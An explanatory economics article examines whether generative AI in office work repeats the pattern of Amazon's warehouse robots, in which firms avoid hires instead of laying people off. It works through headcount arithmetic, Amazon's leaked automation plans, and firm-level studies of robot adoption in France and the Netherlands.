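# Do Office Jobs Follow the Pattern of Warehouse Automation? Evidence from Large Firms

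## How automation removes jobs inside a firm, and how the loss is measured

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. In warehouses and factories, the machines are mostly robots and conveyors. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, firms have turned to generative AI for office work. This software writes text and computer code on request. Amazon uses both kinds of automation. Its warehouse robots let it ship far more parcels without hiring proportionally more workers, and since 2022 it has also cut tens of thousands of corporate jobs. Other large firms have reduced their office staff too, and some have named AI as a reason.

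Office work is following the warehouse pattern if output grows, each unit of output needs less labour, and the firm employs fewer people than it otherwise would, mostly because it hires less and only occasionally because it lays people off. Nobody announces jobs lost through reduced hiring, so finding them takes some arithmetic and statistics.

### Layoffs, attrition and avoided hires

A firm can end up with fewer workers in three ways. It can lay people off, not replace people who leave voluntarily (attrition), or decline to open jobs that its growth would otherwise have required (avoided hires).

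*Labor market flows in the cross section and over time* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2011) starts from the identity that employment this quarter equals employment last quarter, plus hires, minus layoffs, minus quits. Firms record layoffs and quits, but an avoided hire only lowers the number of hires, and nobody records how many there would have been otherwise.

How a workplace sheds jobs depends partly on how fast it shrinks. Davis and colleagues studied more than 277,000 quarterly observations of US workplaces from 2001 to 2010. They found that quits made up a larger share of departures than layoffs at workplaces that shrank by less than 20 percent in a quarter, while layoffs accounted for most of the reduction at those that shrank faster. In a weak economy, fewer people quit, especially at shrinking workplaces, but layoffs at any given rate of shrinkage hardly changed. Because the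 change in employment equals hires minus departures, workplaces shrinking at a given rate must also have hired fewer people. In France, by contrast, earlier research found that even shrinking workplaces adjust mainly through hiring.

Cutting jobs through attrition is slow. A firm that loses a tenth of its staff each year and replaces nobody takes about six and a half years to halve its workforce. If only a twentieth leave each year, it takes more than thirteen. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists expect the "low-hire, low-fire" US job market to continue in 2027. In such a market, an employer that wants to cut staff quickly cannot count on people leaving.

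### The headcount identity

A second identity links staffing to the work done:

headcount = output × workers per unit of output

Workers per unit is output per worker turned upside down, so headcount growth is roughly output growth minus growth in output per worker. If output rises 8 percent and output per worker 5 percent, headcount rises about 3 percent. The shortcut fails for large changes. With output up 100 percent and output per worker up 50 percent, headcount rises by a third, not by half, because the exact calculation divides 2 by 1.5. (Subtracting logarithms gives the exact answer at any size.)

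Suppose an insurer has 10,000 staff who each settle 100 claims a year, or 1 million in total. Over several years it automates parts of the work. Claims double to 2 million, each worker now settles 200, and headcount is still 10,000. At the old rate the insurer would have needed 20,000 people, so automation avoided 10,000 hires without anyone losing a job. The insurer probably kept recruiting throughout, because if a tenth of the staff leave each year, it needs 1,000 new people annually to keep headcount at 10,000.

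But the figure of 20,000 assumes that claims would have doubled without automation. If automation made policies cheaper and so attracted customers, claims might have reached only 1.5 million without it. The insurer would then have needed 15,000 people, and the number of avoided hires would be 5,000. The identity holds by definition in both cases, so it cannot establish the cause. Output per worker also rises when a firm sheds idle staff or moves work to contractors and, if output is measured as revenue, when the firm raises prices.

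### Displacement, cheaper output and new tasks

Economists usually analyse automation task by task. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews a model in which a firm assigns each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. As machines improve, they take over more of the workers' tasks. This process, called displacement, need not remove a whole job at once. If software takes over 30 percent of the work of ten clerks, the firm can manage with seven, provided it can regroup the remaining tasks. It may also keep all ten and give them other work, as *Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022) points out.

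Automation can also preserve jobs by lowering costs, because customers may buy more if prices fall too. According to Hötte and colleagues, technology replaces labour only if output does not expand enough. At the insurer, labour per claim halved, so the number of claims had to double to keep headcount level. If the price had also halved, a one-for-one response of demand to price would have been enough. Prices normally fall by less, because wages are only part of the cost and the firm may keep some of the saving, so demand has to respond more strongly. This condition is hard to meet for much office work. A company is unlikely to run its payroll more often because each run is cheaper, though it might well commission more software.

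The other force is the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call reinstatement in *Automation and New Tasks*. They attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The worst case for workers is "so-so automation", a term del Rio-Chanona and colleagues take from Acemoglu, in which the machine is only slightly better than the person. Workers lose their jobs, but the firm saves too little to create much demand for labour elsewhere.

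Studies from before generative AI tend to support the optimists, at least for whole economies. Hötte and colleagues reviewed 127 studies published between 1988 and 2021 and found more support for job-creating effects than for replacement, although low-skill, production and manufacturing workers did badly. Their review counted studies, so it doesn't show how many jobs were created or lost. Restrepo (2024), in *Automation*, finds that displacement has wide qualitative support too. The two findings are compatible because the new jobs often appear at a supplier or in another industry, where they don't add to headcount at the firm that automated.

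### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Every figure for avoided hires requires an estimate of how many people the firm would have employed without the automation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, note that no experiment compares a world with AI to one without it.

The simplest substitute is to ask managers. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports on a New York Fed survey, conducted in August 2026, of firms in New York and northern New Jersey. Among service firms using AI, 4 percent had laid workers off because of it in the past six months, while about 15 percent had hired fewer people than they would have otherwise. The warehouse pattern would lead us to expect this gap between layoffs and reduced hiring. But about 13 percent had hired more people because of AI, and shares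 of firms reveal little about the number of jobs. The answers also depend on managers' guesses about what their firms would have done without AI.

Researchers with staffing data more often use a difference-in-differences comparison. They measure the change in a group that the technology reached and subtract the change in a similar group that it did not reach. If headcount grew 2 percent at firms that adopted a tool and 6 percent at comparable firms that did not, the estimated effect is minus 4 percentage points, or 40 fewer jobs for every 1,000. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a recession.

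The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the technology. This assumption fails if early adopters were already growing faster, or if some other shock hits them harder at the same time. The technology may also affect the comparison group indirectly. If adopters take customers from their rivals and the rivals shrink, the comparison makes it look as if the adopters created jobs.

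One way to separate AI's effect on jobs from company-wide hiring freezes and expansions is to compare occupations within the same firm. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues did this with Swedish payroll records, comparing occupations that AI could affect strongly with less affected ones. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar control to US payrolls, the decline among young workers in the most affected occupations became notable only in 2024, instead of late 2022. However, if AI savings led a firm to freeze hiring in every department, this comparison would miss the effect.

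The choice of outcome matters as much. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared unemployment among US workers in the occupations where AI use was heaviest with unemployment in occupations where they observed none. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and their test could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. Unemployment is a reasonable measure of layoffs but a poor measure of avoided hires, because a graduate who wasn't hired may have no previous occupation on record or may have gone back to university.

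### Exposure and adoption

Much of this research sorts jobs by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure differs from adoption, which is whether a given firm uses the technology. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, according to exposure ratings, but Anthropic found that real use of Claude covered 33 percent. Including use of other companies' models would raise that figure. Authorising prescription refills at a pharmacy, for example, is rated as fully exposed, but the researchers had not seen Claude do it.

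Estimates of AI adoption depend on what surveys ask. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18 percent of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50 to 60 percent. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put overall use at 17 to 20 percent through early May. In the New York Fed's regional survey, 61 percent of service firms used AI, but at the median adopter only 17 percent of workers did.

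In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking businesses about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A rise in reported AI use across that date partly reflects the broader wording.

### Rival explanations for an office job cut

When a large firm cuts office jobs, automation is one of at least six possible causes. Each implies different answers to which jobs are lost, when they are lost, and how output changes.

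| Explanation | Jobs that should go | Timing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Those whose tasks the new system does, often as vacancies that never open | After the firm deploys the system | Holds or grows |
| Overhiring correction | Recent hires and the units that grew fastest in 2020–2022 | When growth falls short of plan; stops once staffing is back in line | Holds |
| Weak demand | Staff in units with falling sales, whether or not AI can do their tasks | With the fall in orders or soon after | Falls |
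| Higher interest rates | New posts first, above all where growth depends on outside finance | From the rate rise; eases when rates fall | Slows or falls |
| Removal of management layers | Middle managers | In a reorganisation | Holds, at least at first |
| Paying for data centres | Whatever payroll the firm thinks it can spare | With the capital budget | Holds at first; may fall later as projects end |

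If output holds steady after a firm cuts staff, that is evidence against weak demand as the cause. The firm could still be either automating work or correcting overhiring, since surplus staff would have added little output. Comparing output per worker with its level before the overhiring helps distinguish the two. Suppose the insurer's staff settled 100 claims each in 2019, 80 each in 2022 after a hiring spree, and 100 again in 2024 after layoffs. Output per worker rose by a quarter between 2022 and 2024, but only returned to its 2019 level. Only a rise above that level would need another explanation, such as automation. Economists quoted in The National CIO Review's *AI Investment Is Reshaping Where Companies Hire* argue that many companies are still unwinding pandemic-era hiring, which makes 2022 a poor starting point.

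Interest rates are the hardest rival explanation to separate from AI by date. The Federal Reserve raised them by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), and ChatGPT was released during that period. *Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, shows that US job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. They add that these occupations cluster in sectors such as information and finance, which they consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that, when compared by occupation, exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to interest rates; construction, for example, is highly sensitive but barely exposed. The early peak is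 evidence against AI as the cause of the 2022 slump in postings, but much weaker evidence against AI as the cause of a gap that opens inside firms two years later.

A fall in the number of young staff does not identify its cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers at every age from 22 to 65 that hires nobody for a year and lays nobody off. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25 percent while older groups stay level. Anything that stops hiring has this effect, whether it is expensive credit or AI.

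Job cuts that pay for data centres are easy to mistake for automation, since AI is indirectly the reason for them. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta planned capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that the company had two big costs, "compute infrastructure and people-oriented things", and that spending more on one left less for the other. According to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News, he also said that the layoffs were unrelated to Meta's efforts to build AI agents that do work tasks on their own. A tally of job cuts linked to AI could fairly include Meta's, even though, by Zuckerberg's account, software had not taken over the work.

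## Amazon's warehouses: rising volume, fewer workers per building

Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems for $775 million in 2012 and has automated its warehouses in stages since. By mid-2025 it had more than a million robots and about 1.56 million employees, most of whom worked in warehouses, according to Shibu's *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses* (2025). Robots helped with about three-quarters of its deliveries.

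### What the robots do

Most of the robots work in fulfilment centres, the large warehouses where Amazon stores goods and packs orders. Staff there put incoming goods on shelves (stowing), collect the items for each order (picking), pack them, sort the parcels by destination and load them onto trucks.

Picking changed first. *Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout* (Del Rey, 2024) reports that pickers used to walk 10 to 20 miles a day along aisles of shelves. Kiva's robots carry portable shelves to a picker who stays at one station. Pickers still took each item off the shelf, but they no longer spent most of the shift walking, so Amazon expected them to pick more items per hour. Some workers were glad to walk less, but the faster, more repetitive work could cause strains.

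Robots then took over much of what happens after packing. At Amazon's warehouse in Mt. Juliet, Tennessee, a robotic arm called Robin uses suction to lift parcels one at a time from a pile and sets each on a small wheeled robot, which carries it towards the right exit dock. Another model, Proteus, moves heavy carts of parcels to the docks. It slows down around people, so Amazon doesn't have to fence it off. Packing is also partly automated. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026), a tour of the site in Kent, Washington, shows automated packaging machines alongside staffed workstations. The site can handle more than 1 million items a day.

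Handling individual products is harder because they differ in shape, weight and softness. Amazon says its Sparrow arm can grasp a selection of 200 million different products. Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, can pick and stow. But according to Del Rey's *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (2025), Vulcan was active in only a couple of buildings in late 2025, and it worked only the top and bottom shelves of each four-shelf unit while people did the rest.

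People also load the trucks and deal with breakdowns. The press tour of Mt. Juliet started late because staff were fixing a robotic system that had failed. Stenlund (2026), drawing on a visit by Business Insider, reports in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* that automation has shifted work towards monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting at a site in Tracy, California, with hundreds of robots. Delivery stations, the last stop before the customer, have changed least. In August 2026 GeekWire described Amazon's stations as mostly manual, with workers often sorting parcels by hand and loading them into bags for the drivers.

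Some of Amazon's robots fail. In October 2025 the company announced Blue Jay, a set of coordinated arms that combined three robotic stations into one. Writing for Amazon in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology*, Greenawalt (2025) said that Blue Jay had gone from concept to production in just over a year, and that in tests in South Carolina it could already pick, stow and consolidate about 75 percent of the types of item Amazon stores. Amazon planned to make it a core technology at its same-day delivery sites. Although AI simulations had shortened Blue Jay's development, the company had stopped using it by February 2026. Ekpotu's *Robots Rise, Humans Fall* (2026) attributes the decision to high production costs, poor performance and manufacturing problems. Amazon is now developing a modular system called Orbital.

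### Testing two popular figures

Two calculations that the Wall Street Journal published in 2025 are not good measures of the robots' effect, although they seem to show the warehouse pattern directly. Amazon employed an average of about 670 people per facility in 2024, the fewest in 16 years, and it shipped about 3,870 packages per employee, up from 175 in 2015.

The average number of workers per facility depends on the mix of buildings. Del Rey points out that Amazon has opened many small "last-mile" sites, which employ fewer people. Suppose a company has 100 warehouses with 2,000 workers each and 100 last-mile sites with 200 each, an average of 1,100. If it opens another 100 last-mile sites, the average drops to 800, even though no building has lost a worker and the company has hired 20,000 people.

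A bigger problem with the package figure is that it makes sense only as a count of the packages Amazon delivered itself. For 2024, multiplying 3,870 packages by 1.56 million employees gives about 6 billion. Amazon's annual report for 2015 lists 230,800 employees, so 175 packages each makes only about 40 million. Sales outside the cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), were $99 billion that year, or almost $2,500 for each of those packages, so customers must have received far more than 40 million. At the time, Amazon left nearly all deliveries to the postal service and to carriers such as UPS. Most of the 22-fold increase in packages per employee would then come from Amazon taking over its carriers' work. Amazon also relies heavily on contract drivers to deliver these packages, and its headcount excludes contractors.

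Sales per employee is a cruder measure, but it covers the whole retail business whoever delivers the parcels. Amazon's annual reports, the latest of which it filed in February 2026, give these figures:

| | 2015 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees at year end | 0.23 million | 1.61 million | 1.58 million |
| Sales outside AWS | $99 billion | $408 billion | $588 billion |
| Sales per employee | $430,000 | $253,000 | $373,000 |

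Amazon's sales per employee fell by about 40 percent between 2015 and 2021, even as it installed hundreds of thousands of robots. During that time it was also building a delivery network, and in 2017 it bought Whole Foods, a grocery chain whose shops need a lot of staff. After 2021 the company totals follow the warehouse pattern, with sales growing 44 percent over four years while headcount fell slightly. But inflation accounts for part of the sales growth, and 2021 was the peak of Amazon's pandemic hiring, so the company could raise output per worker for a while by making fuller use of the people it already had. The employee count also includes office and AWS staff. Company totals are therefore consistent with robots replacing hires since 2021, but they can't show how many.

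### The leaked hiring plan

Amazon's internal planning is more informative, because it compares staffing with and without the robots. Weise's *Amazon plans to replace more than half a million jobs with robots* (The New York Times, October 2025) describes the company's strategy documents. The automation team expected that by 2027 Amazon could avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need in the United States, saving about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. In 2024 executives told the board they hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without increasing the US workforce, which would mean avoiding more than 600,000 hires. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75 percent of operations.

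The team estimated that the plan would cost less than $10 billion and save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027. A rough calculation suggests the savings are mostly wages. If avoided hires rise evenly from zero to 160,000 over the three years, they add up to 240,000 years of work, so the savings come to $52,500 per year of work. Starting pay at Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, is $19.50 an hour, or about $41,000 for a full-time year before benefits and payroll taxes.

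Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group. A spokeswoman added, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Leaked Amazon Plans Say Robots Will Help It Avoid Hiring 600,000 Workers*, that they "don't represent our overall hiring strategy". A team that wants money for robots has a reason to promise large savings, but Weise told NPR, in WFAE's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025), that some of the documents were presentations to the board and that the board's answer was to do more.

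The spokeswoman also said that Amazon planned to hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holiday season. This is consistent with the plan, which concerns Amazon's total headcount. Like the insurer, Amazon would keep hiring to replace people who leave, and it can take on extra staff for a few busy weeks. Amazon declined to say how many of the 250,000 jobs would be permanent.

Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's worldwide operations, gave a stronger reply. He said that Amazon has long used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, most recently by opening more delivery depots in rural areas. This is the cheaper-output effect inside a single company, and any hiring at the depots would offset some of the avoided hires. The board's target of a flat total suggests that executives expected only a partial offset.

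### What the 600,000 figure assumes

Amazon employed almost 1.2 million people in the US in 2025. If that number stays flat until 2033 and robots make 600,000 hires unnecessary, Amazon would need about 1.8 million people without the robots. In the company's baseline, then, volume doubles but headcount rises only by half, so each worker would handle a third more by 2033 even without the planned robots (2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.33). If staffing had to double along with volume, the baseline would be about 2.4 million people, and the robots would have to make about 1.2 million hires unnecessary.

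Part of the gap between 1.8 million and 2.4 million arises because a company doesn't need twice as many lawyers or cloud engineers to ship twice as many parcels. Amazon has about 350,000 corporate staff worldwide, based on Del Rey's figure that 14,000 layoffs were about 4 percent of them. Even if all 350,000 worked in the United States and none of their departments grew, doubling the other 850,000 workers would bring the total to 2.05 million. To keep the total to 1.8 million, the non-corporate workers would have to become about 17 percent more productive without the new robots. Existing machines and better software could plausibly achieve that over nine years. Giving more delivery work to contractors could plausibly have the same effect on the total, but it would only move jobs to other companies.

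The baseline also assumes that sales would double with or without the robots. Weise noted in the NPR interview that customers buy more when Amazon ships faster, and Amazon uses the robots partly to speed up shipping. If sales would have grown by only 80 percent without them, and output per worker would still have grown by the same third, Amazon would have needed 1.62 million people, and the number of avoided hires would be 420,000.

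The plan relies on robots taking over work faster over time. Avoiding 160,000 hires from 2025 to 2027 means about 53,000 a year. Reaching 600,000 by 2033 would then require avoiding about 73,000 a year for six years, and the remaining steps are the ones robots have so far done badly.

Daron Acemoglu, the economist whose work on displacement and new tasks is discussed above, told the Times that if the plans succeed, Amazon "will become a net job destroyer". A flat workforce alone wouldn't make it one. Jobs would have to disappear at rival firms that lose customers to Amazon, or at Amazon's own older buildings.

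### Shreveport and Stone Mountain

The Shreveport warehouse opened in October 2024 as the model for future sites. Eight robotic systems work together there, and people barely touch an item once it is in a package. According to the documents, the warehouse's thousand robots let Amazon employ a quarter fewer workers there in 2024 than it would have without automation. With more robots, the company expected to employ about half as many workers there in 2026 as it would without automation.

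Shreveport had about 2,000 employees in 2025. If the robots cut the number of workers it needed by a quarter, it would have needed about 2,670 without them, or about 670 more. The building also employs more than 160 robotics technicians, roughly one for every four of those 670 jobs. Their work is an example of the new tasks that automation creates, and they earn at least $24.45 an hour, a quarter more than the starting wage.

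Both percentages are Amazon's own estimates, and the first covers at most three months of operation. The forecast for 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that staff will leave. At constant volume, the building would need about 1,330 people, half the number it would otherwise need. But if volume rose enough that it would otherwise need 4,000, it could keep all 2,000 of its staff. Amazon doesn't publish staffing figures for each building, so outsiders can't easily tell which of these happened.

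Nobody lost a job when Amazon's Shreveport warehouse opened, because the building was new. The same is true of the Virginia Beach warehouse, the first copy of Shreveport's design. When Amazon announced that site, Virginia's governor said the warehouse and a delivery station would create about 1,000 full-time jobs. Residents had no way of seeing how many more jobs an older design would have brought.

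Headcount can fall at existing warehouses. Amazon is converting a building with about 4,000 workers in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta. According to an internal analysis, the building would process 10 percent more items after the conversion with as many as 1,200 fewer people. With the full reduction, each worker would handle about 57 percent more items (1.1 divided by 0.7). Amazon would also rely more on temporary staff, according to the documents. The company said that the final headcount could change and that some converted buildings would end up with more employees.

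These numbers are hard to reconcile with a prediction by Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics. In 2025, Del Rey asked him whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might have fewer once robots could do more of the work. "Not less," Brady answered, because more robots would mean more orders, more errors for people to sort out and more machines to maintain. Headcount equals volume divided by output per worker, so he is right only if a building's volume grows at least as fast as its output per worker. At Stone Mountain, Amazon expected volume to grow by 10 percent and output per worker by more than 50 percent.

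### How turnover replaces layoffs

Amazon planned to shrink the Stone Mountain workforce through attrition rather than layoffs, according to a longer version of the Times article, *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*.

Cutting 4,000 workers to 2,800 this way takes almost three and a half years if a tenth leave each year, but only about six months if half do. Turnover at Amazon's warehouses is towards the high end of this range. Del Rey earlier reported that some teams at the company warned of running out of people to hire, partly because warehouse workers quit or were fired so quickly.

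High turnover also makes robots more attractive to the company. An employer that constantly refills the same jobs has to keep paying to recruit and train people, and if local applicants are running short, each vacancy is harder to fill than the last. If a robot eliminates a position, the employer no longer has to recruit or train anyone for it.

The people who lose out are those who never get hired. The longer article describes a 28-year-old man near Stone Mountain who had passed Amazon's initial screening but could find no slot for the final appointment. He had not seen a job listing at the warehouse for five months, though he used a tool that refreshed Amazon's hiring page every 10 seconds. Nothing proves that the planned robots caused the lack of listings, but if they did, he would be one of the workers Amazon avoided hiring.

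### What has happened since the leak

Amazon's total headcount rose by about 1 percent in 2025, to 1.58 million, while sales outside AWS rose by about 11 percent. The gap is in line with the plan, though higher prices account for some of it and corporate layoffs in October held the headcount down. Unit growth in the stores business reached 15 percent in the first quarter of 2026, the fastest since the end of the covid lockdowns, chief executive Andy Jassy said in the company's results. Sales need to grow by only 8 percent a year to double between 2024 and 2033, and at 15 percent a year they would double in five years. Later quarters are harder to interpret because Amazon moved its Prime Day sale in most large countries from the third quarter to the second, which cut third-quarter sales growth by about 4 percentage points, according to Amazon (2026).

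Seasonal hiring doesn't fit the plan as well. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* that Amazon said it would take on 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States for the 2026 holidays, up from 250,000 a year earlier. This 20 percent increase is larger than the growth in units. If robots were already replacing labour across the network, the holiday peak should need fewer extra people per parcel. But Amazon may be using temporary workers for jobs that permanent staff once did, as it planned for Stone Mountain, in which case seasonal hiring would rise even as total labour per parcel fell.

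Amazon is still expanding automation. GeekWire reports that it planned to more than double its fleet of robotic arms in 2026, even though it cut at least 100 office jobs in its robotics division in March. According to Business Insider, an internal project called Tetromino aims to create fully automated delivery stations. Amazon called the details inaccurate and said the project was one of many early-stage ideas. In its 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon says it is "still in the early stages" with robotics and remains one of the country's largest job creators. *Amazon Puts a Million Robots Behind Its AI Ambitions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Jassy was still citing a million robots in October 2026. The company had announced the same round number 16 months earlier. A count of robots is a poor guide to labour saved because it treats a wheeled shelf-carrier the same as an arm that does a picker's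 job.

### The conditions that made the model work

Amazon could automate this way partly because warehouse work consists of a few movements repeated many times. In a building that handles a million items a day, saving one second per item saves about 280 hours of work daily, which can justify an expensive machine. Brady said in Nusca's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) that Amazon aims to eliminate "every menial, mundane, and repetitive job out there". People still do the tasks that vary most, such as freeing a stuck robot.

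Warehouse work also has a unit that is easy to count. Amazon can say that robots will save 30 cents an item because an item picked, packed and delivered is much the same unit of output in Shreveport as in Stone Mountain. Managers can forecast volume, divide by items per worker and decide how many people to hire. Few offices can make this calculation. An insurer can count claims, but a legal department that reviews twice as many contracts may have started reviewing ones it used to skip.

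Whether higher output per worker eliminates jobs depends on sales growth. Under the plan, output per US worker doubles by 2033. If sales double too, Amazon keeps its 1.2 million people, but with flat sales it would need only 600,000. High turnover gives the company some room for error. When growth at one building falls short, as Amazon expects at Stone Mountain, enough resignations can remove the surplus of workers within months. An employer whose office staff stay for a decade would have much less room for error.

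Amazon also controls the buildings, so it could design Shreveport around the robots, down to how goods arrive at each workstation. It planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. The robots work best in buildings laid out for them, and even a recent warehouse may need rebuilding first. Stone Mountain, for example, was five years old when its conversion began.

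## What happened to staff at manufacturers that bought robots

Amazon is one company with no comparison group, so studies of many firms are a useful check on its figures. Most of these studies cover manufacturers, and most find that firms that bought robots went on to employ more people than similar firms that did not. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) lists such results for France, Spain, Denmark, Canada and the United States.

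Counting employees at the robot buyers' rivals as well removes much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the warehouse pattern, in which a firm employs fewer people than it otherwise would.

### Robot buyers in France

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. They identified robot buyers from customs records, French suppliers' client lists, an industry ministry survey and tax files showing which smaller firms had claimed a special allowance for robots. They probably missed some small buyers and counted them in the comparison group, because a firm had to declare robots from elsewhere in the European Union only if its imports of equipment and materials from there reached €460,000 that year.

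The search found 598 robot buyers, which accounted for about 1 percent of the firms but 20 percent of manufacturing employment. Twelve of the 21 manufacturers with more than 5,000 workers bought robots, compared with 37 of the 34,280 with ten workers or fewer.

The researchers then compared changes at firms that bought robots with changes at other firms in the same narrow industry, adjusting for location and for size and productivity in 2010. Value added, their measure of output, is sales minus the cost of materials and other inputs. The labour share is the part of value added that goes to wages.

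| Change at robot buyers relative to similar firms, 2010–2015 | Every firm counts equally | Firms weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | +20.4% | +9.4% |
| Hours worked | +10.9% | +5.4% |
| Value added per hour | +9.5% | +4.0% (could be zero) |
| Labour share | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |
| Production workers' share of employment | −1.6 points | −0.6 points (could be zero) |

In the first column, output grew by 20.4 percent and output per hour by 9.5 percent, so hours grew by 10.9 percent, consistent with the headcount identity. The subtraction is exact because the figures are changes in logarithms. The second column is a better guide to large firms because it weights firms by employment, while the first gives a workshop with 20 staff as much weight as a carmaker. Hours grew half as much in the second column as in the first.

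Production workers, whom the authors define as people in unskilled industrial jobs, became a smaller share of the workforce, but their number did not clearly fall. With all firms weighted equally, it rose by an estimated 4.6 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, while total staff rose by 7.8 percent.

### How adopters can grow while their industry shrinks

Suppose two firms each make 1,000 units a year with 100 workers. One buys robots that cut the labour needed per unit by 30 percent, lowers its price and takes half of its rival's sales. It now makes 1,500 units with 105 workers, while the rival makes 500 units with 50. The robot buyer employs 5 percent more workers, but total employment at the two firms has fallen from 200 to 155.

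Under the method behind Amazon's hiring plan, the robot buyer avoided 45 hires, because making 1,500 units at the old rate would have taken 150 workers instead of 105. The industry also lost 45 jobs. But without the robots, the firm would not have won the extra customers and would still employ 100 people. It can therefore be correct to report avoided hires, assuming the same sales with or without robots, and also job growth compared with a similar firm that has no robots.

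Comparing a robot buyer with its rival can also exaggerate the buyer's growth. The buyer added only five jobs, an increase of 5 percent, but the gap between the two firms was 55 percentage points because employment at the rival fell 50 percent.

To see whether French robot buyers had taken work from their rivals, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated how much of each firm's market belonged to competitors with robots. This share varies even among firms in the same main industry because they sell different mixes of products. A plastics firm that also makes car parts, for example, may compete with far more robot users than one that doesn't. A firm's hours fell by 2.5 percent relative to other firms when robot-buying competitors held 10 percentage points more of its market. Allowing for this effect also reduced the robot buyers' gain, weighted by employment, from 5.4 to 3.5 percent, which is no longer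 clearly different from zero.

These two estimates give the effect on a whole industry. Take one with 100,000 workers, 20,000 of them at firms that buy robots:

- The buyers' own growth of 3.5 percent adds 700 jobs.
- Robot-buying competitors hold, on average, 15.6 percent of a firm's market. At 2.5 percent per 10 points, that removes 3.9 percent of all jobs, or 3,900.

The industry therefore loses 3,200 jobs, or 3.2 percent, when the share of its workers at robot-buying firms rises from zero to 20 percent.

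The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Other reasonable versions of the calculation give losses of 1.2 to 4.1 percent, and an earlier draft by Acemoglu and colleagues estimated 1.6 percent. When they compared whole industries directly, the losses ranged from 1.4 to 2.9 percent, but none of those estimates was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

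Newer data from the Netherlands support the French result. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen studied 46,914 industrial firms from 2009 to 2020, of which 218 imported robots. Compared with similar firms, the importers raised output by about 15 percent and hours worked by 4.3 percent, while their labour share fell by 4.6 percentage points. At firms without robots, a typical increase in competitors' robot use (one standard deviation) reduced hours worked by 6 percent.

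The staffing records of a company as large as Amazon can't show the full effect of its robots, because some of the lost jobs may be at rival retailers.

### Firms that were growing anyway

Robot buyers may also have already been on course to grow faster than other manufacturers. A manufacturer with a full order book, for example, may buy machines and hire people at the same time. Adjusting for size and productivity in 2010 removes only part of this problem, because it doesn't account for what managers expected to sell in 2013.

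Dutch data on a wider range of technologies suggest that the problem is serious. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) used a government survey of firms' spending on outside automation services. The survey covers all private industries except finance, and the services include warehouse systems, self-service checkouts and automated customer service. The researchers looked for spikes, which they defined as years in which automation spending, as a share of costs, was at least three times the firm's usual level. Between 2000 and 2016, 10,422 of the 35,567 firms had at least one spike.

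Employment at firms with an automation spike grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than at firms without one. But in a comparison of only the firms that automated, aligned by the year of their biggest spike, employment growth slowed after the spike and even turned negative. A companion paper, *Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020), reports a similar slowdown inside and outside manufacturing.

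Firms that automated appear to create jobs when compared with firms that never did, but much less so when compared with their own earlier growth. The second comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of automation, though the authors call it purely descriptive, and firms may automate just as their growth is about to slow. Some French research they cite also found that employment fell at robot buyers when it tracked firms around the date of purchase.

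### Who leaves, and how quickly

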